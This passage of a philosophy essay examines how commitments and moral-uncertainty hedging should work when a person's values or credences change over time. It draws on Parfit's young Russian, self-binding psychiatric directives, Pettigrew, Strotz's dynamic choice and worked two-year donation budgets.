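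### Why the two kinds of missing consent differ

Imagining a fair bargain on behalf of both theory-agents and people of the distant future overlooks a difference between them. Neither can consent to anything today, and a theory-agent will never be able to consent or refuse. But a person born in 200 years will be able to, and she may have to live under an arrangement that she rejects.

A future person's consent is also harder to imagine than an unconscious patient's. A doctor can try to learn the patient's convictions from her family or a card in her purse, but the future person has no convictions yet, and the arrangement may influence the ones she forms. Hume noticed that people come in time to regard a family of usurpers as their lawful princes, and then obey willingly because they think the title already exists. If Ruth and Omar's descendants own every field for two centuries, the tenants'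 children may grow up thinking this is natural. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the original division was fair.

Bargaining models have a related weakness. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024) that much of people's moral thinking approximates what rational bargainers would agree to. Lloyd replies in a commentary, *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* (2026), that this theory cannot easily explain people's judgments about future generations. This is perhaps unsurprising, because people who do not yet exist have nothing to offer in return for a concession.

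People who make a lasting division can still try to justify it to those who will inherit it. *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack, 2019) starts from the claim that principles of distribution should be justifiable to everyone who will be subject to them, including future generations. The settlers can partly meet this demand now by asking what a tenant's grandchild could reasonably say against their boundaries. But they cannot answer for her, and she may find their reasons less convincing than they do, so they also have reason to leave her a practical way to refuse. For example, they might lease fields for 30 years at a time instead of selling them, and let whoever is then of age vote on the next terms. The donor has no comparable reason to keep a contract between her theories open to renegotiation, because never revisiting it may waste her money but will not deny anyone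 a say.

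## Parfit's young Russian: commitments that outlast a change of values

A donor wrongs nobody by reopening a contract between her own theories. But people sometimes distrust their later judgment and try to stop themselves from reversing a decision. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who does this with his wife's help, and philosophers disagree about whether he can later undo the arrangement.

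### A promise to a man who changes

A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he knows that ideals can fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he one day asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". She promises. In middle age, he no longer holds these ideals and asks her to revoke the document, telling her he releases her from her promise.

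The case for letting him do so is that whoever receives a promise can normally waive it, and no form of words takes this power away. Parfit compares the husband to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, his begging for one does not release you. But we can suppose that the middle-aged husband is thinking clearly.

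On that supposition, Parfit argues, the wife can consistently refuse only if she thinks that he is, in some sense, not the man she is committed to. Parfit can make sense of this thought because he is a reductionist about identity. She may see the loss of her husband's ideals as something like the death of the man she married. If you promise a dying friend to help his children, nobody can release you once he is dead, and she may see her own promise in the same way. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe this.

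### Whose land the young man gave away

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this argument proves too much. Parfit also finds it plausible that a person can commit only his present self, so if the middle-aged landowner is someone else, the young man had no more right to sign away his inheritance than a neighbour's. If he is the same man, he can release his wife from her promise. The young man seems to need his later self to be a different person for the promise to bind and the same person for the gift of land to be valid.

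The young Russian's case differs from that of a mother who leaves her house to charity although her children would otherwise have inherited it, because she owns the house and he doesn't yet own the estates. If he had inherited the land at 20 and immediately given it to the peasants, they would own it, and a change of heart 30 years later would come too late.

Beck also points out that the wife has probably changed over 20 years. If weaker psychological connections weaken a commitment, hers has weakened too. Her husband has also kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, so he should keep some of his power to release her. Beck suggests that if the man she married has in effect died, she is his widow, and nobody is left who can revoke the document.

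Parfit's view also has an awkward consequence for ordinary debts. Suppose Omar borrows 30 units from Ruth when he is 20 and is a very different man at 60. If his obligation has weakened, Ruth's claim has shrunk because he has changed. Parfit answers a similar worry by saying that others can see through a man who blames this morning's bank robbery on a past self, but Omar may be sincere. It seems better to treat the older Omar as the younger Omar's heir. He still has the education that Ruth's money bought, and he takes on the debt with it.

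### One life to lead

Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, denies that facts about psychological connections settle who counts as the same agent. Suppose the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do, and each can move your limbs. You will get nothing done until they agree, because they share one body. The need to act therefore makes you one agent now. It also unites you with your future self, because most of what people care about, such as careers and friendships, takes years. She argues that you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead, rather than the reverse.

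In the Russian's case, this seems to favour the husband. The young man could plan to give the estates away only because he counted on being the one who would inherit them. Having treated the older man's inheritance as his own, he can hardly disown the older man's decisions. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way of making decisions together. A state can repeal its own laws, but a new government still has to repay what the last one borrowed abroad. Similarly, the husband could waive a promise his wife made to him, but not one he had made to the peasants.

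Korsgaard adds that "you are not a different person just because you are very different", provided that you brought the change about or are responsible for it. If a surgeon rearranges your character without your consent, the continuity that matters may be lost. So if the Russian gave up socialism after years of reading and argument, he is the same agent and has changed his mind. If somebody drugged him, he may not be the same agent. Many people lose their ideals in neither way. They make richer friends and get used to comfort, without ever deciding to give their ideals up. Korsgaard leaves open how to classify a person whom tragedy or trauma has transformed.

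### Promises to oneself

Suppose the young man had no wife and simply promised himself to give the land away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces the difficulty with such promises to Hobbes, who wrote that "he is free, that can be free when he will". Marcus Singer turned it into an argument in 1959. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you and can therefore release you. But nobody can release himself from a duty, so nobody has duties to himself. Singer concludes that a promise to oneself merely expresses determination.

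Followers of Kant often answer that some duties, such as respecting one's own humanity, don't come with a power of release, but this is little help with promises, which normally do. Cohen, the critic of Nozick, answers Hobbes more directly by arguing that a ruler whose law applies to himself must obey it *until* he repeals it. The philosopher Kanygina adds that releasing oneself takes more than giving in. In her example, Linda, a diabetic who knows the risks, craves cake and tells herself that a piece or two will do no harm. Her weakness doesn't validly cancel her duty to look after her health, just as a careless "yes" to someone else may not amount to consent. On this view, a promise to oneself has some force against an impulse but little against a considered change of mind.

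In *The Importance of Self-Promises*, Rosati asks why people would need to make promises to themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she answers that people use these promises to govern themselves, by staking their own authority on carrying out a decision.

A later self can also have a complaint. Paul Schofield argues that a person can make demands on herself from different points in her life. On his view, a smoker of 20 owes a duty to the person who will have lung cancer at 60, and cannot waive it on that person's behalf. Schofield also thinks that the *young* Russian wrongs the older one by binding him in advance. Critics find this view too strict because it seems to forbid the often sensible choice of taking a drug that cures a severe illness now but has moderately bad side effects later.

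The donor could commit 60 units to someone or something in three ways.

| The donor's commitment | Who can release her | What she owes if she changes her mind |
|---|---|---|
| She promises 60 units to a malaria clinic | The clinic | The 60 units |
| She promises 60 units to herself in old age | She can now, according to Hobbes; only her older self can, according to Schofield | Perhaps some provision for her old age |
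| She vows to stay loyal to the health theory | Nobody needs to | Nothing to the theory |

An ideal cannot hold anyone to a vow, though a vow to an ideal may seem the most binding commitment of all because the ideal cannot release anyone from it. If the Russian's wife had a duty to refuse his request, it came from her promise to him and not from socialism. He could have made the gift more secure by promising the land to the peasants, because then only they could have released him.

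### Instructions for a later crisis

In a *psychiatric advance directive*, a person who is well gives instructions for her care in a later mental health crisis. In a *self-binding directive*, she also consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment and asks her doctors to overrule her if she refuses it. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances she wrote it for, and that a member of the treatment team signs it with her.

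*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey in which 77 percent of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder favoured such directives. Of the 463 supporters whose written reasons the researchers analysed, 89 percent said that illness distorted their thinking. But 40 percent of the 65 opponents who gave reasons said that their thinking when unwell could be valid. Fewer than 6 percent of the people invited completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

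Researchers have much less evidence about how people feel after being held to such instructions. Dutch law has provided for enforceable directives since 2008, but few people have completed one, and doctors rarely use them to compel treatment. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed thirteen professionals and seven people with directives for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. Most said the main benefit was greater autonomy. One person explained that without her directive, doctors would have had to wait until she became dangerous, which she never did. A psychologist described a patient who had asked for medication as soon as possible and took longer to recover when treatment was delayed. Among the risks, participants mentioned that people were disappointed when professionals did *not* follow their directives. But the researchers found the seven people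 with directives through professionals, so they may have missed people with grievances.

Two other studies provide indirect evidence. *Why have I not been told about this?* surveyed people with bipolar disorder about advance plans in general. Among the minority who had used a plan in a crisis, half said others had highly or completely respected it, and 60 percent felt they had recovered faster and had a better experience of treatment. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports interviews with 1,353 patients in ten European countries three months after involuntary admission. About 63 percent approved of their admission and 37 percent disapproved. These patients had not requested admission in advance, but the results suggest that doctors should not take later approval for granted.

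Someone with bipolar disorder usually recovers from an episode. Unlike a person with advanced dementia, she can then judge what her doctors did and rewrite the directive before the next one.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems cheerful and enjoys simple pleasures. He imagines that years ago, when she was well, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she ever developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin argues that treating her would violate her autonomy. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying the day, from *critical interests*, which concern whether one's life as a whole goes well by one's own considered standards. Margo can no longer reconsider those standards, so he thinks her earlier decision remains in force.

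The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995, in *Dworkin on Dementia*, that people who sign such documents may know little about what living with dementia is like, and cannot reconsider once they find out. She doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed, and thought the patient's present contentment should count for more. She also discussed Parfit's question of whether someone who has changed so much is still the person who signed.

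Dresser's objection about ignorance is strong, especially since a mistake would deprive Margo of a life she enjoys. But even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument does not help the young Russian. In his argument, Margo's old decision stands because she can no longer make a new one, whereas the middle-aged husband has made a new one.

### Weighing past and future values

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, looks for a compromise between a person's selves. He scores each option by how much the person values it at different times in their life, gives each time a weight, and adds up the results. In his main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She has always valued the police career at 2 and conservation at 6. But she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity, and that as a police officer she would come to value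 her career at 18. If she chooses conservation, her values will not change.

If her future self has weight *w*, the police career scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w* = 2 + 16*w*, and the conservation career scores 6. She should join the police if *w* is more than 1/4. With equal weights for her past, present and future selves, the police career scores higher, about 7.3 to 6.

Pettigrew is wary of equal weights because they can reward people for adapting their values to their surroundings, even to an oppressive society. Other things being equal, he would give more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present ones. Past selves can count too, especially if they made sacrifices. In another of his examples, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with friends to practise and study, but two weeks ago she came to prefer physics. Her earlier efforts helped her get the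 university place she now wants, so Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to their original purpose, as a granddaughter might consider the wishes of a grandmother who made sacrifices for her education.

Suppose the young Russian values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 2, while the middle-aged man values giving it away at 2 and keeping it at 8. Each gives his own values a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3.

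| Who sets the weights | Giving the land away | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| The young man | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| The middle-aged man | 4.4 | 6.2 |

Each self has taken the other into account, and they still disagree. A person can use the method to choose once she has set the weights, but it doesn't determine which of her selves should set them. The middle-aged man would give the land away if he assigned his younger self a weight above 3/7, but it isn't obvious why he should. The young man sacrificed less than Blandine did, since he was giving away land he had not yet received.

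Pettigrew doesn't average a person's past and present *beliefs* in this way. The person's latest beliefs normally include what she learned earlier, and all her selves aim at the truth. When you choose for a group, its members can complain if you consult only your own desires, but not if you use your best-informed beliefs. The donor's 0.6 and 0.4 are degrees of belief about which moral theory is true, so her old credences get no extra weight. Her past self would have a better case if her basic desires had changed without her deciding that the old ones were mistaken.

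### Learning and drifting

The same contrast helps explain when people should bind themselves. Suppose the donor, whose credence in the health theory is 0.6, plans to spend a year reading philosophy. She thinks her credence is equally likely to rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.4. The average of these is her current credence, and she expects to be better informed either way, so she has no reason to guard against the change.

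Now suppose she is certain that her credence will be 0.3 in five years. If she thinks good evidence will lower it, she should lower it now, just as someone who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will make her 70 percent confident of rain should be 70 percent confident today. If she stays at 0.6, she must expect something other than good evidence to change her mind. In Pettigrew's example, a person who has just eaten magic mushrooms knows that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. We should defer to our future beliefs only if we expect to reach them by a rational process.

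A predictable shift in one direction is therefore a warning sign. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit 10 percent of his pension to effective charities now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew treats this as drift and thinks Fernando should make the commitment. This is probably right if Fernando's preference will change only because he has become less generous. But at 65 he may also know things about his children's needs that he could not have known at 35, and then the change is partly a response to evidence.

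Precommitment is a disadvantage when it stops a person from using new evidence. Suppose that each of the donor's 100 units does 1 unit of good only if it goes to the cause favoured by the true theory. If she fixes a 60/40 split now, the expected good is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. If conclusive evidence will arrive next year, she can do 100 units of good by waiting. But if she expects no evidence, and fears that by next year she will want to spend half the fund on a boat, waiting and then splitting the rest the same way would do only 26 expected units of good, so she should fix the split now.

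In practice, it is hard to tell the two kinds of change apart. People whose values have drifted often say that they have learned something, and a young idealist may decide in advance that anything that could change his mind is corruption. The Russian asked his wife to refuse if he *ever* changed his mind. Taken literally, this would apply even if he changed it because he had found out that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. He could instead have asked her to refuse unless he gave a reason that would have moved him when he was young.

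This would have given her the difficult role of judging his reasons. Doctors have a related problem with self-binding directives. According to Gergel and colleagues, the main concern is how to be sure that a person's capacity to decide is impaired when doctors intervene early. Doctors can at least look for signs of an illness they have seen before, whereas the wife has no such test for lost ideals.

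The donor can make the judgment easier by tying her precommitment to the causes of drift she fears. She might give the 60 units to trustees who can move them to another charity after hearing the arguments and waiting six months, but can never return any of the money to her. She could then not use it to buy the boat, however good her reasons sounded, but a new argument about global health could still change where the money goes.

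## A two-year budget when moral credences change

A donor who hedges between moral theories may want to trade one year's budget against another's, as Lloyd's theory-agents do in *Priorities*. The trade works only if she still carries out the later part after her credences have changed. Economists have asked since the 1950s how a person should plan when she expects to want something different later, and their work suggests three ways to approach the trade.

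### Ulysses and the Sirens

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz studied a person who has a fixed stock to consume and foresees everything correctly, but still abandons her plans. Suppose she always gives the current year's consumption a weight of 1, the next year's 0.5 and the following year's 0.4. In 1956 she weighs 1957 against 1958 at 5 to 4. In 1957 she weighs the same two years at 2 to 1, so she consumes more that year than she had planned. Strotz proved that she will always confirm her earlier plans only if each further year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, she weighs 1957 against 1958 at 2 to 1 in both years.

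Strotz called a person who never notices this problem a spendthrift. Someone who notices it can *precommit* by removing her later options or attaching a penalty to them. Alternatively, she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond generalised the analysis to other cases in which preferences reverse over time. He contrasted a myopic chooser, whom economists now usually call naive, with a sophisticated one. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

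The usual illustration is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail home to Ithaca. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out his options. A *naive* Ulysses assumes that he can follow any plan. He sails unbound, meaning to continue home, but stays on the Sirens' island for ever. A *sophisticated* Ulysses predicts what he will want once he hears the song and rules out any plan he would not carry out. He has his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. A *resolute* chooser would sail unbound, listen, and go home because that was the plan. Defenders of resolute choice do not generally claim that Ulysses could do this, because the song changes what he wants.

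Few people seem to plan as the sophisticated Ulysses does. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, the economists John Hey and Gianna Lotito report an experiment in which very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, and the naive slightly outnumbered the resolute.

### Trading this year for next year

A donor has 100 units to spend this year and another 100 next year, and cannot save or borrow. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral theories, A and B. On A, the best cause is a vaccination campaign that is already under way, and a unit spent on it is worth 3 this year but 1 next year. On B, the best cause is a climate treaty that governments will negotiate next year, so a unit spent on it is worth 1 this year and 3 next year. On each theory, money for the other cause is worth nothing. Before the second year, the donor will read new arguments, which are equally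 likely to move her credences to 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B or to the reverse.

If she hedges proportionally each year, both causes get 50 units in year one. In year two, each gets either 80 or 20, which averages 50. She can therefore expect 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 on A and 50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200 on B.

But she could spend all of year one's money on vaccines and all of year two's on the treaty. This swap is worth 100 × 3 = 300 on each theory.

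A naive donor adopts the swap because it is the best plan available. She gives 100 units to the vaccination campaign, and a year later she divides the new budget by her current credences, as she always does. The treaty gets 20 or 80 units, an average of 50, so B's agent can expect only 150, while A's agent can expect 300 + 50 = 350.

A sophisticated donor anticipates this. B's agent would not exchange an expected 200 for an expected 150, so the donor rejects the swap and splits both budgets. A resolute donor makes the swap and sticks to it, even if she is 80 percent confident in A by then.

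The sophisticated donor loses value by being cautious. If A is true, splitting both budgets is worth 230 or 170, depending on which way her credences move. If B is true, it is worth 110 or 290. The swap would have been worth 300 in all four cases. Her choices fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of self-defeating choices, which leave an agent with a strategy that is surely worse, by her own lights, than another she might have had.

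She could avoid the loss by binding herself in advance, for instance by signing next year's 100 units over to the treaty now. A partial commitment would also be enough. If the treaty were sure to get all 100 units after a shift towards B, its agent would break even with a guarantee of 33.3 units after a shift towards A, since 3 × (100 + 33.3)/2 = 200.

### An average that stays at one half

The swap would fail even if the donor did not change her mind. If she read no new arguments and her credences stayed at 0.5, dividing year two's money according to current credence would give the treaty 50 units, again worth 150.

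The two figures match because the donor can rationally expect no net change in her credence, just as she could before her year of reading philosophy: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A donor who divides each year's money by current credence therefore gives the treaty an expected 50 units in year two, whether or not it received nothing in year one, because she takes no account of the earlier concession.

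So a hedger needs some resolve to complete a trade even when her opinions are steady. Resolve is easy to justify in that case, since she still thinks what she thought when she made the plan. She also has little reason to abandon the swap after a shift towards B, since it gives the treaty 100 units and her new credences alone would give it 80. Keeping the swap is harder to justify after a shift towards A, because she would then spend the entire budget on a cause that she considers 80 percent likely to be worthless.

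### Replaying the two years

Lloyd's replay rule offers a compromise. Under this rule, the donor does what would be right if she had always had her present credences and evidence. In year one, each theory's agent owns half of each budget. The agents agree to the swap, expecting the donor to enforce it, and the vaccination campaign gets 100 units.

Suppose her credences then shift to 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. In the replay, A's agent owns 80 units each year and B's agent owns 20.

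1. Without a deal, A's agent scores 80 × 3 + 80 × 1 = 320, and B's agent scores 20 × 1 + 20 × 3 = 80.
2. Under the best deals, vaccines get all of year one's money. If the treaty gets *b* units in year two, A's agent scores 300 + (100 − *b*) = 400 − *b*, and B's agent scores 3*b*.
3. A's agent accepts if *b* is at most 80, and B's agent accepts if *b* is at least 26.7.
4. Position Maximin selects the midpoint, so the treaty gets (26.7 + 80)/2 = 53.3 units.

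The Nash solution gives the same answer, because the product of the two agents' gains, (80 − *b*)(3*b* − 80), is largest when *b* is 53.3.

If the credences shift to B instead, the agents' positions are reversed. B's agent would score 320 without a deal, more than the 300 she could get from year two alone, so in the replay she takes all of year two's money and part of year one's. A's agent is left with between 26.7 and 80 units of year one's money, and the midpoint is again 53.3. But the donor has already given the vaccination campaign 100 units and cannot recover the other 46.7. She can now decide only how to spend year two's money, and all of it goes to the treaty.

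The treaty therefore receives 53.3 or 100 units in year two, an average of 76.7, which B's agent values at 230. The vaccination campaign receives 46.7 or nothing in year two, so A's agent can expect 300 + 23.3 = 323.3.

| Plan | Worth on A after a shift to A / to B | Average on A | Worth on B after a shift to A / to B | Average on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both years by current credence | 230 / 170 | 200 | 110 / 290 | 200 |
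| Swap, and keep it | 300 / 300 | 300 | 300 / 300 | 300 |
| Year one to A, then split by current credence | 380 / 320 | 350 | 60 / 240 | 150 |
| Year one to A, then apply the replay rule | 347 / 300 | 323 | 160 / 300 | 230 |

In every case, the replay is better than splitting both budgets. A sophisticated donor who knows she will follow the rule can therefore spend year one's money on vaccines and leave neither agent worse off. She gets much of the benefit of a binding contract without having to bind herself.

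Even under this rule, the trade is not always worthwhile for B's agent. If the donor expected her credences to move to 0.9 in one theory and 0.1 in the other, whichever theory gained, the treaty would get only 26.7 units after a shift towards A. B's agent could then expect 3 × (26.7 + 100)/2 = 190, less than the 200 from splitting both budgets. With these payoffs, the trade stops being worthwhile once the favoured theory's credence would rise above 0.875.

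A second difficulty is that B's agent collects her payment whether or not she has earned it. Suppose the donor had split year one's money equally and then applied the replay rule in year two. The treaty would still get 53.3 or 100 units, so B's agent could expect 50 + 230 = 280, while A's agent could expect only 150 + 23.3 = 173.3. If B's agent knew how the donor would reason, instead of trusting the donor to enforce the contract, she would keep her 50 units in year one and still collect in year two.

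The averages in the table also assume that both agents share the donor's view that the new arguments could favour either theory. In Lloyd's case, each agent is certain of her own theory and so expects the oracle to favour it. The donor has a credence of 0.5 in B, and a credence of 0.4 that B is true and she will shift towards it. If B is true, the arguments therefore have a 0.8 chance of favouring it. B's agent would then expect 254 from splitting both budgets, 204 from a swap that the donor does not keep, and 272 from the replay. She would still refuse the unkept swap and accept the replay.

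### What the new arguments are worth

The donor might also wonder whether to bind herself at all when she is about to learn something. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility will never prefer to ignore free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

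The theorem holds because, whatever the evidence shows, a person who has seen it can still choose the option that looked best beforehand, and she will switch only when she expects to gain. Averaged over the possible results, choosing afterwards is therefore at least as good as choosing now. The theorem assumes that she learns by *conditionalisation*, which means that when she becomes certain of something, her new credences equal her old credences on the supposition that it is true.

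Suppose the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness, and a unit of value on A counts the same as a unit on B. If she committed year two's money now, she would choose the treaty, which scores 0.5 × 300 = 150, over vaccines, which score 0.5 × 100 = 50. If she waits and her credence shifts towards A, she chooses vaccines, which score 80 against the treaty's 60. If it shifts towards B, she chooses the treaty, which scores 240. Waiting therefore scores (80 + 240)/2 = 160 on average, 10 more than committing now, so the arguments are worth 10 to her.

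This is a reason not to sign the money over in advance. Strotz thought that people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and that they will even pay to keep their options open.

We can score the hedger's plans in the same way. If she splits both budgets, her result after a shift towards A is worth 0.8 × 230 + 0.2 × 110 = 206 by her new credences. After a shift towards B it is worth 0.2 × 170 + 0.8 × 290 = 266, so the average is 236. The same calculation gives 286 for spending year one's money on vaccines and then splitting by current credence, 300 for keeping the swap, and about 305 for the replay. The donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness also spends year one's money on vaccines, and scores 310.

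The replay slightly outperforms a binding swap because it makes some use of the new arguments. More surprisingly, a sophisticated hedger who gives up the swap because she would break it, and B's agent would object, ends up with 236. She would have had 286 if she had made the swap and broken it. Between people, such an objection can stop a trade because a partner who expects to be cheated can refuse and keep her money. B's agent has no money to keep, and the donor has in effect let an imaginary partner veto a plan that she herself expects to do more good.

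The hedger could cite Lloyd, who denies that anyone can meaningfully compare units of choiceworthiness between moral theories. If he is right, scores such as 236 and 286 are meaningless, and the donor cannot say that a gain of 150 on A outweighs a loss of 50 on B. She can still compare the plans on each theory separately. Keeping the swap then beats splitting both budgets whatever happens, but the unkept swap does not come out ahead, because it is better on A and worse on B.

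Good's theorem applies to the donor as a whole and guarantees nothing for any one of her theories. Under the replay rule, once the treaty is due all of next year's money, a shift in credence towards B cannot give it any more, while a shift towards A cuts the amount to 53.3 units. B's agent would therefore pay to keep the donor from reading the new arguments, even though she is certain that B is true.

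The theorem has limits even for a single agent. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, on some plausible decision theories, it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a donor who can say only that her credence in B is between 0.4 and 0.6. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and that people should make their acts depend on the answer to a question. On that advice, the donor should still be wary of the binding swap, since it makes her spend year two's money the same way whatever the arguments turn out to be.

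### Keeping a plan after the reasons have changed

In *Connections* (2012), the online version of a chapter from his 1990 book, McClennen presents resolute choice as a solution for agents whose way of evaluating options does not fit standard expected utility theory, rather than for every change of mind. A proportional hedger is such an agent, so his argument seems to fit her well. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he says that rational people can coordinate with their future selves, and suggests that similar reasoning could show how different people can rationally follow common rules.

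He thinks a good plan can be defended both when a person makes it and when she has to carry it out. The swap passes part of this test. After a shift towards A, the donor can use her new credences to value both years together. Splitting both budgets would have been worth 206 and keeping the swap is worth 300, so she has reason to be glad she didn't refuse it. But if she now divides year two's money by current credence, the two years will be worth 0.8 × 380 + 0.2 × 60 = 316, so she would rather break the swap than keep it.

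The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses a puzzle with a similar structure, invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a toxin that will make you ill for a day, and will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking the toxin gains you nothing. But if you know that you won't drink it, you can hardly intend to. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier conclude that a rational person would form the intention and then drink the toxin. In their view, being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best overall, even if that sometimes requires an act that does not. Many people find this conclusion incredible.

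The donor has less reason to be resolute than the person offered the toxin. The billionaire pays only someone who intends to drink it, but the donor can give year one's money to the vaccination campaign even if she intends to spend next year's money however she then thinks best. She needs resolve to get the benefit only if she has already decided not to act without the consent of B's agent.

Michael Bratman defends resoluteness on different grounds. He thinks there is general rational pressure to stick to a plan unless there is a problem with it, and that a planner should care about how she will see things when the plan ends. Someone who means to save for retirement but spends each contribution on a treat will regret it. This is a good argument against giving in to temptation, but it gives the donor little reason to keep the swap. If she drops the treaty after a shift towards A, she will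 have no cause for regret unless her credences move back. By her new credences, year two's money is worth 60 if she keeps the swap and 76 if she splits the money.

Opponents of resolute choice find it hard to understand how someone could choose against her own preferences just because she once made a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if the donor values keeping her commitments, her assessment of the outcomes should already include that value. She might care enough about being steady to accept 60 instead of 76. She would then keep the swap because she now prefers to, and a sophisticated donor who knew this about herself could have relied on it from the start.

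How much resolve she needs depends on how far her credences move. Suppose again that she maximises expected choiceworthiness. After a shift to 0.7 in A, the treaty is still the better use of all of year two's money, by 90 to 70, because a unit spent on it does three times as much good if B is true as a unit spent on vaccines does if A is true. This advantage disappears at 0.75. At 0.99, vaccines score 99 and the treaty 3, so a donor who still kept the swap would be spending everything on a cause she is almost sure is worthless. A resolute donor could reasonably plan to keep the swap after moderate shifts and drop it after extreme ones, provided the new credences come from evidence and not from drift.

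### Hedden on rationality over time

The argument so far has assumed that it is a defect if a person's choices fit together badly over time. Hedden denies this in *Time-Slice Rationality*. A time-slice is a person at a single moment. Hedden argues that, for judging rationality, two time-slices of one person are related in much the same way as time-slices of two different people. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's later book, quotes the book's two central claims, that all requirements of rationality concern a single time, and that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

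On this view, the donor who departs from last year's plan in year two is no more irrational than a new director who departs from her predecessor's. Hedden's thesis also conflicts with conditionalisation as a rule about how later credences must fit earlier ones, and with Reflection, the principle that your credences should match those you expect to have later. The donor can still reason in much the same way about her average of 0.5, because if she regards herself next year as a colleague who will have read more, she has reason now to give weight to that colleague's expected opinion.

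In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni draws on Hedden to explain why he doubts that rationality requires a person's choices to be consistent over time. On this view, the sophisticated donor's sure loss resembles what often happens when several people each act sensibly but together do worse than they could have. People can often solve this problem with a contract. The donor in year one cannot make a contract with next year's donor, but she can give the money away before next year's donor controls it.

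In 1955, Strotz similarly called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". He compared her to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the proceeds, then dies. Since the brothers care about one another to different degrees, whoever is in charge may want to put the estate into an irrevocable trust before the next brother takes over. Strotz doubted that respect for people's own choices could settle whether this should be allowed, because we would still have to decide which brother's choice to respect.

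Others think Hedden goes too far. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of finishing a degree, which takes years and seems to need a stable commitment to a field of study. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement that extends over time, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. The donor's plan to fund the treaty, for example, does not specify which delegations to support, and she will achieve little if she never decides. But this requirement applies to plans she still has, and it does not obviously require her to keep a plan she now has reason to give up.

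If Hedden is right, we still need to explain why a person who reverses herself looks irrational. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, suggests that we want to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and that a reversal strikes us as irrational when the person has missed a chance to hide something unflattering. A donor who lets the vaccination campaign go first and then finds reasons to skip the treaty's turn looks bad, even if her reasons are good.

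On Hedden's view, the donor in year one should still predict what she will do next year as carefully as she would predict what Omar will do, since both are facts about the world. The replay rule suits someone who accepts Hedden's view because it depends on her present credences and evidence and on which choices she has faced, not on whether she has kept to her earlier plans. By following it, she can capture much of the gain from the swap without supposing that last year's plan binds her.

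### Whether breaking the swap wrongs anyone

If Ruth and Omar made this swap, Ruth would still owe Omar his units even after everyone had lost faith in his cause, whereas the donor owes no one in this way. If B is true, people may suffer because she dropped the treaty. But she would have to give that possibility the same weight of 0.2 even if she had never thought of a swap and had given year one's money to vaccines on a whim.

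She may still have planned badly, though the mistake need not be in year two. The naive donor gave 100 units to vaccines because she assumed she would fund the treaty in year two, without asking whether she would follow through. The later change of course reveals no mistake by a donor who expected to break the swap but judged vaccines the better use of the first year's money anyway. Nor does it reveal a mistake by a donor who had every reason to expect her credences to stay near 0.5 and then met an argument that nobody could have foreseen.

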